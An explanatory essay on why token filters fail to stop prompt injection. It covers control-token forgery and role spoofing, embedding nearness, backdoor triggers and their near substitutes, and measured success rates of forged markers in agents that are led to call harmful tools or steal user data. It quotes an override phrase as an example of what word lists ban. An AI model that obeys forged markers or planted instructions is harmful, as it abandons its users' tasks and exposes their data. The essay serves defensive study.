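# Why removing forbidden tokens often fails to remove their effect on a language model

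## How text becomes vectors, and what a token filter removes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The network computes only with lists of numbers, so a separate program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number. Companies that run these models, and developers who build products on them, often try to block harmful input around this stage by deleting certain strings, refusing messages that contain them, or changing how the tokenizer encodes them. This is called sanitization. It often fails, because an attacker who can no longer use one token can sometimes get the same behaviour from the model with a different input. This is largely because of the step just after the tokenizer, where each number selects a vector and the model then computes with the vector instead of the number.

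### From characters to vectors

A computer stores the message "hello world" as eleven bytes, one per character, with 104 for "h", 101 for "e", and 32 for the space. In GeneNetwork's copy of tiktoken, a tokenizer OpenAI publishes for its models, the source code comments use this same message as an example. The code first splits the text by a fixed pattern into "hello" and " world", keeping the space with the word that follows it. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, each piece is a single token, with ids 31373 and 995. Rarer text takes more tokens. The phrase "goodbye world" takes three, as does the nonsense word "helloqqqq", which becomes "hello", "qq" and "qq".

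The vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a 1994 data compression technique that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted for machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). BPE starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. In English, "t" and "h" would soon merge into "th", and "th" and "e" into "the". The only setting is the number of merges, and the final vocabulary size is that number plus the size of the starting alphabet. GPT-2 starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters and adds 50,000 merges. An end-of-document token brings the total to 50,257.

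To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies merges in the order it learned them, so the same string always gives the same tokens. This is the string's canonical tokenization, but other sequences from the same vocabulary spell the same string. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat" with a leading space, which could be one token, a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. The network can process these alternatives even though the tokenizer does not normally produce them.

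An id is only an index, and 31373 is not "more" than 995 in any way that matters. The model holds a table $E$, the embedding table, with one row for each token in the vocabulary $V$. Each row is a list of $d$ numbers that training has adjusted (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2), and this row is the token's embedding. If $i_j$ is the id of the $j$-th token in the message, the lookup is

$$x_j = c_{i_j}^{\top} E = E_{i_j}, \qquad E \in \mathbb{R}^{|V| \times d}.$$

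Here $c_{i_j}$ is a "one-hot" vector, all zeros except for a single 1 at position $i_j$, and multiplying the table by it picks out one row. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) uses this layout, with one row per token, while *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses an equivalent layout with one column per token. For "hello world", the network receives rows 31373 and 995, along with information about their order. Its layers then combine and transform these vectors, and a final step uses the result to compute each vocabulary token's probability of coming next.

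A small proof follows from the formula. Write $F$ for everything the model does after the lookup, so that its prediction for a prompt of $m$ tokens is

$$p = F(E_{i_1}, \dots, E_{i_m}).$$

If two different ids, $a$ and $b$, have identical rows, $E_a = E_b$, then replacing $a$ with $b$ anywhere in the prompt changes neither the arguments of $F$ nor $p$. No instruction in the prompt could make a standard model respond differently to the two ids, because its first layer receives the same input either way.

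The two ids may still have different probabilities as outputs. The final step uses a second table, the unembedding matrix, and *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) notes that some models learn this matrix independently while others reuse the embedding table. With an independent matrix, the model could assign $a$ a higher probability than $b$ even though it cannot distinguish them as inputs.

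Two tokens do sometimes have identical vectors, at least briefly. In *StruQ*, a defence against attacks hidden in data, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) added new reserved tokens to existing models. They found that fine-tuning alone was not enough to teach the models a vector for a new token from scratch, so they started each one as a copy of an ordinary token's vector. For example, the token that opens a section started with the vector for three hash signs. The reserved id and the ordinary id were interchangeable as input until further training made their vectors differ.

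Attackers cannot count on a trained model having two tokens with identical vectors. In practice, they need a different vector, or several in a row, that produces the same behaviour. Neither the formula nor the closeness of two rows in the embedding table is enough to determine whether such vectors exist.

### Control tokens and chat templates

A chatbot's network receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. A fixed format called a chat template joins the messages and marks who wrote each one. Most templates use control tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for marking structure.

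OpenAI's (2025) guide to the "harmony" format for its gpt-oss models shows how the format encodes the question "What is 2 + 2?". The sequence opens with token 200006, which marks the start of a message. The ordinary word "user" comes next, and token 200008 separates this header from the question. Token 200007 ends the message. Another 200006 and the word "assistant" follow, and the model continues from there. The roles also determine priority when instructions conflict. System messages come first, followed by those from the developer, the user and the model itself, with tool output last.

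*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct rule for telling who is speaking in such a format: go back to the most recent control token and read the role word just after it. The rule is simple enough for a two-layer network to carry out, but it works only if the template alone can place control tokens in the sequence.

That condition matters because models read a lot of text from strangers. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in that text. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the model to wire money to a certain account. Role spoofing is a prompt injection that makes the email's text appear to come from the user, whose instructions take priority over anything in an email.

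Control tokens also have a written form, a short string in brackets that appears in templates and documentation. Many tokenizers convert this string to the reserved id wherever they find it, including inside the email. Anyone who can type the string can therefore make the model treat the email as finished and the text that follows as a message from the user. Willison (2024) reports in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared this to SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website carelessly pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can use the right punctuation to end that command and start another.

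Chen and colleagues trace the same flaw back to early payphones. The telephone network used a 2600 Hz tone, sent over the same line as the caller's voice, to signal that the caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced that pitch, and people used it to make free calls. Commands and data shared one channel, so the network could treat data as a command. Databases now avoid this problem with prepared statements, in which the programmer supplies the command as one argument and the visitor's text as another, so the database never parses the text as a command.

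People disagree about how far the comparison with SQL injection holds. David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and data differently, and a prepared statement enforces the difference. A language model has no such division inside it and only predicts the next token, so David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. Both views can be right because they can apply to different steps. Ordinary software converts text to control ids, and engineers can repair that step the way they repaired SQL injection, but the repair does not guarantee how the network will treat the vectors afterwards.

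### Four kinds of filter

Operators have roughly four ways to keep a dangerous token or phrase away from the model.

| Filter | What it acts on | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a string | Characters, before tokenization | The message without the string |
| Rejecting the input | Characters, before tokenization | Nothing |
| Re-encoding a control token's text | Token ids | The same characters, as ordinary tokens |
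| Banning words by list | Words and phrases, chosen for their meaning | Nothing, or the message without them |

Deleting a forbidden string once can create a new copy of it. If a filter removes "cat" from "cacatt", the remaining letters spell "cat". Chen and colleagues therefore run their filter repeatedly until the text stops changing. They also delete double hash signs, which are not control tokens, because attackers had some success using them in place of the real marker. Deletion damages harmless text too. For *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) wrote 200 test items that require a model to copy, count or edit its own control strings. Across five models, accuracy was only 8.5% without a filter, and it fell to 2.2% when a filter deleted the strings.

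An early incident suggests that a token filter can also fail if it checks only the input. In 2023, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini was using GPT-4 for programming when it abruptly began to talk about obesity. According to Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby …*, the system ignored the end-of-document marker when a user typed it, but his request had led the model to write the marker itself. The model then continued as if a new document had begun. Carlini could only guess at the cause, and OpenAI was not worried about anyone exploiting it.

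Rejecting the message avoids the problem of leftover text. The tiktoken library does this by default, raising an error if it finds the written form of any control token. But this check blocks discussions of the tokens as well as attacks. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of Sourcegraph, a maker of coding tools, the programmer krzysztop described running into a block of this kind while working on files for learning about language models, which contained the strings. krzysztop asked for a way to allow them and learned that the block was meant to prevent prompt injection.

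Re-encoding changes the token ids but not the text. In tiktoken, the written form of GPT-2's end-of-document token can become either the single id 50256 or seven ordinary ids, depending on a setting. Willison shows the same choice for Microsoft's Phi-3, where one marker becomes either id 32001 or six ordinary tokens. A log of the text looks identical in both cases. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tokenizer runs on the server, so the defender controls this choice, not the attacker, although the usual option for making it covers only tokens that a configuration declares special.

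A cleaner way to get the same result is to encode each message separately and insert the ids of the control tokens afterwards, much as a prepared statement keeps a database query separate from user input. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* describes a change to this method. In the first tokenizer, the markers around a user's message were plain strings, which the software encoded together with the message. From the second version on, the markers were control tokens with their own ids, so the software never had to build one long string that the tokenizer could parse incorrectly.

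Filters that delete, reject or re-encode control tokens can work from a complete list, because a vocabulary has a known number of these tokens. Word lists that ban phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" are meant to block a meaning. David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways.

### The argument in premises

The case against relying on such filters fits in four premises and a conclusion.

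1. A filter acts on strings or token ids.
2. The model acts on vectors.
3. Permitted inputs can produce vectors that the model treats like the forbidden ones.
4. Someone can find such inputs and deliver them.

Therefore, filtering a token does not remove its effect.

The conclusion is about guarantees, so it would hold even if a filter stopped nine attacks in ten and was well worth having. The first two premises are close to definitions, given the lookup above. The argument does not cover defences that inspect vectors, such as the detector Edelman and colleagues propose, which checks the model's internal activations for signs that it has treated a tool's output as the user's words.

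Premise 3 is an empirical claim that could be true of one model and false of another. Researchers usually measure "treats like" by the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. A model would be evidence against the premise if its attack success rate fell to that of plain text once the forbidden vector was removed, and stayed there whatever permitted input replaced it. A change of architecture might also undermine the premise. Some researchers would add a vector for the sender's role to every token, so that text from a tool could not arrive with the same vectors as text from the user. Edelman and colleagues note that the designs of this type they reviewed were reported to have better resistance, but that nobody had tested them against forged control tokens.

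Premise 4 requires more, because an attacker has to send text and cannot write vectors into a running model. Zhan and colleagues replaced the vector at a marker's position directly, and they acknowledge that no attacker could do this by sending bytes. Such a result can support premise 3 but leaves premise 4 open. A proof that no string can get past the filter and produce a suitable substitute would refute premise 4. Repeated failure by adaptive attackers, who know the filter and search for ways around it, would also cast serious doubt on it.

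The search has to be thorough. Chen and colleagues defended a Llama model by combining the filter with special training, then tried nine hand-made variations on their delimiters. The best variation succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended model and 1% of the time against the defended one. An automated search guided by the model's gradients still broke the defended model in 58% of cases. That search needs access to the model's internals, which an attacker has with an open model but usually lacks with a closed one.

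## What it means for two embeddings to be near

An attacker who needs a permitted substitute for a banned token can start with the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the banned token's. Two tokens with identical embeddings are interchangeable as inputs to a standard model. Whether two tokens with nearly identical embeddings are nearly interchangeable depends on how one measures closeness and on how the later layers process the small difference.

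### Distance and direction

Researchers mostly compare embeddings in two ways. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine similarity compares only the vectors' directions. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and is 0 for vectors at a right angle.

$$\lVert x-y\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2},\qquad \cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

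Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, instead of hundreds or thousands, and the banned token sat at (1, 0).

| Permitted token | Euclidean distance from (1, 0) | Cosine similarity with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.78 |

Suppose a banned token has the embedding (1, 0) and two other tokens have the embeddings (3, 0) and (1, 0.8). The token at (3, 0) is nearer by cosine similarity because it points in the same direction as the banned token, but the token at (1, 0.8) is nearer by Euclidean distance, at 0.8 rather than 2. An operator who also banned the nearest neighbour would therefore ban a different token depending on the measure.

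The design of the network gives some reason to prefer cosine similarity. Tokens influence each other in attention layers, where each token's vector takes in a weighted mix of the others. Before attention, the network rescales every vector. Many recent models do this with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024, *How Smooth Is Attention?*). This step turns (1, 0) and (3, 0) into the same vector, so the first attention layer responds to them identically.

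Length matters again after the first attention layer, because the usual design adds the layer's output to the original vector, not the rescaled one. If the banned token starts at (1, 0) and its substitute at (3, 0), and the layer adds (0, 1) to both, they move to (1, 1) and (3, 1). These vectors point about 27 degrees apart, so the next layer receives different directions. A cosine similarity of 1 therefore guarantees a match at the first attention layer but not at later ones. In GPT-2, it doesn't guarantee a match even at the first layer, because the model adds a position vector to each embedding beforehand.

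Under either measure, every token has a nearest neighbour, even if that neighbour is far away, so a ranking alone doesn't show how close two tokens are. A measurement of a control token's neighbours therefore needs to give their distances as well as their order.

### Three kinds of nearness

Input nearness is closeness between rows of the embedding table. Internal nearness is closeness between the vectors the network computes after some number of layers. Behavioural nearness is closeness between the results, such as next-token probabilities or the attack success rate. An operator cares about behaviour, but the embedding table shows only input nearness.

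The only firm link between the three kinds of nearness is that identical inputs to a standard model stay identical through every layer. Two tokens that start close together can move apart as the layers transform them, and two that start far apart can end up in the same place. An attacker only needs a substitute that makes the model behave much as it would with the forbidden token. The substitute might be a distant token, several tokens in a row that have no single embedding to compare, or, if the attacker can insert vectors directly, a vector that matches no token.

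*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of movement in a model with a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains a model to give when a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears. In this study, the trigger made Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. The researchers compared the model's internal vectors for ordinary requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger added.

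At layer 1, the harmful requests looked much the same with and without the trigger, and both groups were far from the ordinary requests. By layers 11 and 21, the requests with the trigger had begun moving towards the ordinary ones. At layer 31, near the end of the network, they were more similar to ordinary requests than to harmful requests without the trigger. These are averages over whole prompts in a deliberately corrupted model, so they do not give a rate at which ordinary token pairs drift. They do show that the first layer can be a poor guide to what the model will finally do.

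### How far a small difference can grow

Mathematicians have a standard way to limit how much a function can amplify a difference. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the definition: a function $F$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is some number $K$ such that

$$\lVert F(x)-F(y)\rVert\le K\,\lVert x-y\rVert\quad\text{for all }x,y.$$

A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most $K$ times the change in its input, for some fixed $K$. The smallest such $K$ is the function's Lipschitz constant, which is 1 for $\tanh(x)$. The square root has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.

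An operator who knew a Lipschitz constant $K$ for a whole language model could prove that the model will keep refusing a request when the input changes slightly. Suppose the model refuses a request and would comply only if some output score moved by at least $m$. Then it also refuses every input less than $m/K$ away from the first. With $m=1$ and $K=1000$, that distance is 0.001, so the guarantee is useful only if another token's embedding lies that close.

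$K$ is hard to estimate for a deep network. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that if one layer stretches a difference by at most $K_1$ and the next stretches the result by at most $K_2$, the pair stretches it by at most $K_1K_2$. Twenty-four layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about 17 million. The real constant may be far lower, since the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. But finding the exact value is NP-hard even for simple fully connected networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

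Attention makes matters worse. Kim and colleagues proved that the standard form has no Lipschitz constant at all if its inputs can be of any size. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token's vector is a single number. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of all the numbers, with weights that depend on products between them:

$$f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

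where $a$ is a learned constant. When $x_i=0$, every product is zero, all $N$ weights equal $1/N$, and the output is the plain average. The speed at which the output changes as $x_i$ moves away from zero is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac{1}{N}.$$

The variance measures how spread out the numbers are and has no upper limit, so no fixed $K$ can cover every case. For example, with $a=1$ and three tokens at 0, −100 and 100, the output at the first position is 0. If the first token moves from 0 to 0.1, the products become 0.01, −10 and 10, and the exponential puts almost all the weight on the third token. The output then jumps to about 100, moving roughly a thousand times as far as the input.

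Real models avoid the unlimited case because they rescale vectors before attention, which keeps their lengths below some radius $R$. Castin and colleagues worked out what remains. For the masked attention in text generators, where each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, they proved that the constant for a sequence of $n$ tokens is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\lVert V\rVert\,\big(\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(n+1)+n\big)^{1/2}.$$

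Here $A$ and $V$ are matrices of learned numbers, and the double bars denote how much each can stretch a vector. The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so going from 100 to 10,000 multiplies it by about ten.

Castin and colleagues constructed inputs to the attention layers of real models for which sensitivity did grow at this rate, so the growth is not merely an artefact of a conservative proof. On extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, sensitivity grew more slowly, close to $n^{1/4}$, in the BERT language model and in an untrained GPT-2. In the trained GPT-2, sensitivity did not follow this pattern and could grow faster than the square root. The researchers traced this to a link between the length of the input and the size of its vectors after rescaling.

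These measurements concern the local Lipschitz constant, which describes how sensitive the model is to very small movements around one input. An attacker who swaps tokens moves the input across the whole gap between two embeddings, and the sensitivity at the first does not determine how the model responds to the second. A proof would have to bound the sensitivity across that gap and multiply the bounds of dozens of layers. The resulting bound would be far too large to guarantee that neighbouring tokens act alike. Kim and colleagues designed a different form of attention that has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size, but their bound for it also grows with sequence length.

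A loose bound allows neighbouring embeddings to behave very differently but isn't evidence that they do, so we need experiments to find out.

### The uneven layout of the embedding table

A given distance can also mean different things in different parts of the embedding table. Many methods for analysing neural networks assume that data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat from close up, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption on token embeddings in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* and rejected it.

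The test counts the tokens within a given radius of a chosen token as the radius grows. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a solid block. In general the count grows like $r^D$, where $D$ is the dimension, so a plot of log count against log radius should be a straight line with slope $D$. If the slope changes by more than chance would explain, the tokens around that point do not lie on a smooth surface.

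Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser assumption that allows the surface some thickness. For example, a sheet of paper is three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness and two-dimensional at larger scales. For such a shape, which they call a fiber bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise.

They ran the tests on every token in four open models.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that failed the manifold test |
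|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 |

All the models except Pythia also had a few tokens that failed the looser test. About one token in a thousand failed, and a single reliable failure is enough to refute the claim that the whole table is a smooth surface. The test can reject smoothness but can't confirm it, so the table may not be smooth around the other tokens either. The estimated dimension also varied widely across the table. At small radii in Mistral-7B, it was 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter.

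This variation causes trouble for any operator who wants to ban every token within a fixed distance of a dangerous one. Robinson and colleagues put the dimension around the hash sign in GPT-2 at about 53. At that dimension, widening the radius by 10% takes in roughly 156 times as many tokens ($1.1^{53}$), so a small error in the radius would mean banning either almost nothing or much of the language. The right radius would also differ between tokens and between models. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, for example, have the same vocabulary but markedly different irregular tokens.

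The evidence that these irregularities affect a model's behaviour is weaker. Robinson and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embedding table persist into a typical model's output. They expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to get less stable responses, but they left testing this for later work. Their smoothness test also depends on an estimate of how sharply a surface can curve and still count as smooth, which they made by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. A smooth but very crumpled surface could also fail the test.

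### Secret triggers as a test of nearness

Backdoored models allow a more direct test because the experimenter knows exactly which words cause the effect, and can change the trigger a little at a time to see how much of the response remains.

In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) trained FLAN-T5-small, a very small model with 80 million parameters, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews. Afterwards the phrase made the model label 99% of negative reviews as positive. The word "seriously" alone did so for 21%, compared with about 10% for the full phrase in a model without the backdoor. The word's embedding was identical to the one in the trigger, but it had little effect alone because the model had learned to respond to the phrase.

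Synonyms did far better. With a different trigger, "Give your honest opinion", replacing "honest" with "truthful" or "sincere" kept the success rate above 99% on the same kind of review. With "candid", the rate was 96% on those reviews but only 67% on Yelp reviews. Raghuram and colleagues took this to suggest that the model represents the synonyms in similar ways. They may be right, but the trigger's other three words were unchanged and might have caused most of the effect. Replacing "honest" with an unrelated word would help to distinguish the two explanations.

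Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, ran a similar experiment on three larger models and looked at embedding distance directly. They inserted the trigger "James Bond" into 150 training examples, about 3% of the total, and gave those examples the wrong label. In Llama 3.2-3B, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with the full name. It succeeded 43% of the time with "James" alone and 41% with "Bond" alone, about twice the base error rate of 20%. Reversing the two words cut the success rate sharply, even though the model received the same two embeddings. Replacing "James" with "Jim", a close neighbour, left a weaker but noticeable response.

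They then trained models on "James Bond" and two more triggers, built from words that ranked among its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. "James" alone now succeeded as a trigger 71% of the time. When the extra triggers came from words ranked 51st to 100th, "James" stayed at 43%, so adding more triggers does not by itself explain the difference. With 20 other tokens between "James" and "Bond", the success rate fell to 44% in the model trained on one trigger but held at 86% in the model trained on close neighbours.

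| Model and training | Full trigger | Part of the trigger | Comparison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small, one trigger (Raghuram and colleagues) | 99% | 21% | about 10% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, one trigger (Sivapiromrat and colleagues) | 87% | 41–43% | about 20% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, with close neighbours (Sivapiromrat and colleagues) | 88% | 52–71% | not given |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, one trigger (Li and colleagues) | 70% | 32–66% | not given |
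| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trigger (Li and colleagues) | 50% | 6–48% | not given |

The last two rows come from a test in which Li and colleagues cut a made-up eight-letter trigger into ten fragments and attached each to 50 harmful questions. Their figures only partly support their conclusion that a trigger's influence is largely independent of its exact form. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, dropping the last letter reduced success only from 50% to 42%, but the final three letters alone achieved 6%. For another trigger in the same model, one fragment did slightly better than the original. With 50 questions per fragment, differences of ten points could easily be due to chance. The comparison also lacks a rate for the same questions with no trigger, so it is hard to know how much of a 30% result comes from the fragment and how much from damage that the training did to the model's refusals in general.

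A trigger's position can also affect how well it works, even when its tokens stay the same. When Raghuram and colleagues moved their trigger from the end of the review, where the model had learned it, to a random place in the middle, its success rate fell from 99% to 35%. Li and colleagues found that position had little effect in most of their tests, but one trigger's success rate fell from 66% at the start of a prompt to 18% at the end.

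Input nearness has some predictive value, but how far a response spreads to nearby tokens depends on training, so the same two tokens can be good substitutes in one model and poor ones in another. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found a possible reason when they searched for the part of the model that held the backdoor. Training had changed the embedding table more than any other part, as measured by Euclidean distance. Cosine similarity varied much less from part to part, and they inferred that the vectors had changed more in length than in direction, although their cosine figures exceed 1, which is impossible for an ordinary cosine. Resetting the embedding table to its original values and retraining it on clean data lowered the triggers' average success rate only from 90% to 87%. Doing the same to the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately between rounds of attention,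 cut it to 27%, which suggests that the response was stored mostly in layers that a comparison of embeddings does not examine.

Backdoors are an imperfect stand-in for control tokens. A backdoor takes a few hundred examples to plant, while control tokens appear throughout a chat model's training, in fixed places and a fixed order. That training could make the model respond to a narrower range of inputs, or make it more likely to recognise the same structure in other forms.

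### Models that look up the token again

All of this assumes the network uses the token id once, to select a row of the embedding table, and works only with vectors afterward. Several recent designs use the id again in later layers.

One such design is the value embedding. In attention, each token supplies a vector called a value, which other tokens mix into their own. The network normally computes the value from the token's current vector. As *Memory Attention* (2026) explains, a value embedding adds a row from a further table, selected by the token's id:

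$$v_t=W h_t+\lambda\,E'_{i_t}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the current vector, $W$ is a learned matrix, $E'$ is the extra table and $\lambda$ sets how much the table contributes. The 24-layer model in *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, has an extra table in every other layer. Together, these twelve tables hold as many numbers as the input embedding table. Two tokens with identical input embeddings could have different rows in all twelve.

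Not every design that brings back the original token has this effect. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) reports that deep layers, unlike shallow ones, work better with some information about the original token that context has not altered. In one version, the network computes this information from the input embedding, so tokens with identical embeddings still give identical results. In another, the Bank of Values, the last third of the layers take their value vectors from tables indexed by token id, so tokens with identical embeddings can give different results. *L³* (2026) describes a layer that can also distinguish such tokens, because it takes both the current vector and the token id as inputs.

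*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's V4 models, which have up to 1.6 trillion parameters divided among many sub-networks called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts. In most layers the token's current vector determines which ones, but in the first several layers a fixed formula chooses them from the token id alone. Two tokens with identical embeddings can therefore go through different experts and come out different. No Lipschitz bound on the embeddings can hold in that case, because any such bound requires identical embeddings to produce identical outputs.

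These models act on a token's id as well as its vector, because the id helps determine which calculation they perform. A substitute that relied on having almost the same embedding as the forbidden token would therefore be less dependable, while one that worked by other means, such as a rephrased request, would work as well as before.

Another kind of lookup can give tokens with distant embeddings the same stored vectors. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, a memory module that uses the last few token ids to retrieve stored vectors in the middle of the network. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such layers in blocks 2 and 15, and *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models with a similar mechanism. A gate reduces the memory's contribution when it doesn't fit the current context, so a mismatched memory may not change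 the result much. Before the lookup, Engram merges tokens whose text differs only in details such as capitalization. A word in capitals and the same word in lower case can therefore retrieve the same memory, even if they have different ids and distant embeddings. If a filter bans only one of those ids, the other can still retrieve that memory.

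## Control tokens: text, identifier or vector?

When an attacker forges a control token in an email or a web page, its text, identifier or vector could make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The characters look like a boundary between messages. The tokenizer may also turn them into a reserved id, which selects a vector that appeared at real boundaries throughout the model's chat training. Re-encoding control tokens removes the id and its vector but leaves the characters, so how much it helps depends on which of the three causes the model to follow the instructions.

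*Same Bytes, Different Authority* is the most direct attempt to separate the effect of a control token's text from that of its identifier. Zhan and colleagues kept the text identical and changed only its encoding. In three of four model families, the attack lost most of its effect when the text was encoded without the reserved ids. An attacker who could search for substitutes for those ids recovered most of the lost effect.

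### One text, two encodings

The main experiments use InjecAgent, a set of simulated tasks for agents, which are models that can call software tools. In each case, a user asks for something, the model calls a tool, and the tool's reply contains an instruction planted by an attacker. In "direct harm" cases the instruction is to call a harmful tool, and in "data stealing" cases to send the user's data to the attacker. Zhan and colleagues put the instruction in a forged block that appears to end the tool's reply and begin a system message. They counted a success whenever the model's next response called the attacker's tool. In at least 97.5% of successes the response called no other tool, so the model had dropped the user's task.

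They compared four versions of each attack. The first three are identical as text.

| Version | Forged markers | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved ids | One reserved id each | Normal encoding |
| Ordinary pieces | Several ordinary tokens each | Normal encoding |
| Matched control | One reserved id each | Some words split into extra pieces |
| Plain words | None, only labels such as "System:" | Normal encoding |

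The matched control is there because splitting the markers has a side effect. It adds between 7 and 33 tokens to the prompt, and a change in tokenization can alter a model's behaviour even when the text stays the same. The control adds the same number of tokens by breaking up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool's reply, and it keeps the reserved ids. Zhan and colleagues then measured what they call the identity gap, a difference between two attack success rates (ASR):

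$$\Delta=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{matched control}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{ordinary pieces}}.$$

This comparison probably understates the value of the ids. The control splits words in ways the tokenizer never would, while the pieces of the marker are the tokenizer's standard encoding of those characters. If unusual splits make the attack less effective, they do so in the control, which shrinks the gap.

Between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes changed from one identical run to the next. The models always chose their most probable next token, but the server grouped requests differently between runs, which affected the rounding. So Zhan and colleagues ran each test three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant every time.

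### What the reserved ids were worth

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over runs on 400 cases, and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Attack | Plain words | Ordinary pieces | Matched control | Reserved ids | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
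| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since the control's success rate stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack's. Removing the reserved ids lowered the success rate by 39 to 66 points in Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS. In Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the attack succeeded less often with the forged markers encoded as ordinary tokens than with no markers at all.

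Qwen3-8B behaved differently, with a gap of 8 points for direct harm and one too small to distinguish from zero for data stealing. Ordinary pieces still scored about 50 points higher than plain words, so the markers' appearance accounted for most of the attack's effect. Zhan and colleagues confirmed this by capitalizing one letter of each marker, which left the number of tokens unchanged. This lowered the attack's score by 39 points in Qwen3-8B, but changed it by less than 5 points in either direction in the other three families.

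Resemblance to the marker had opposite effects in the two smallest models. In Llama-3.1, direct-harm attacks succeeded 52% of the time with plain words, 46% with a lookalike of the marker and 40% with the exact marker split into ordinary tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the rates were 20%, 40% and 75%. An operator who tested a re-encoding filter on one of these models would learn little about its effect on the other.

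The gaps stayed large in further tests. Llama-3.1 had a gap of 55.2 points in a smaller test, and 55.0 when Zhan and colleagues ran the same cases through different software. Two more forged blocks, written in advance, gave gaps of 55 and 62 points. Placing the extra pieces directly after the first marker challenged the result most. They disrupted the attack more there and cut the Llama-3.1 gap to 44 points.

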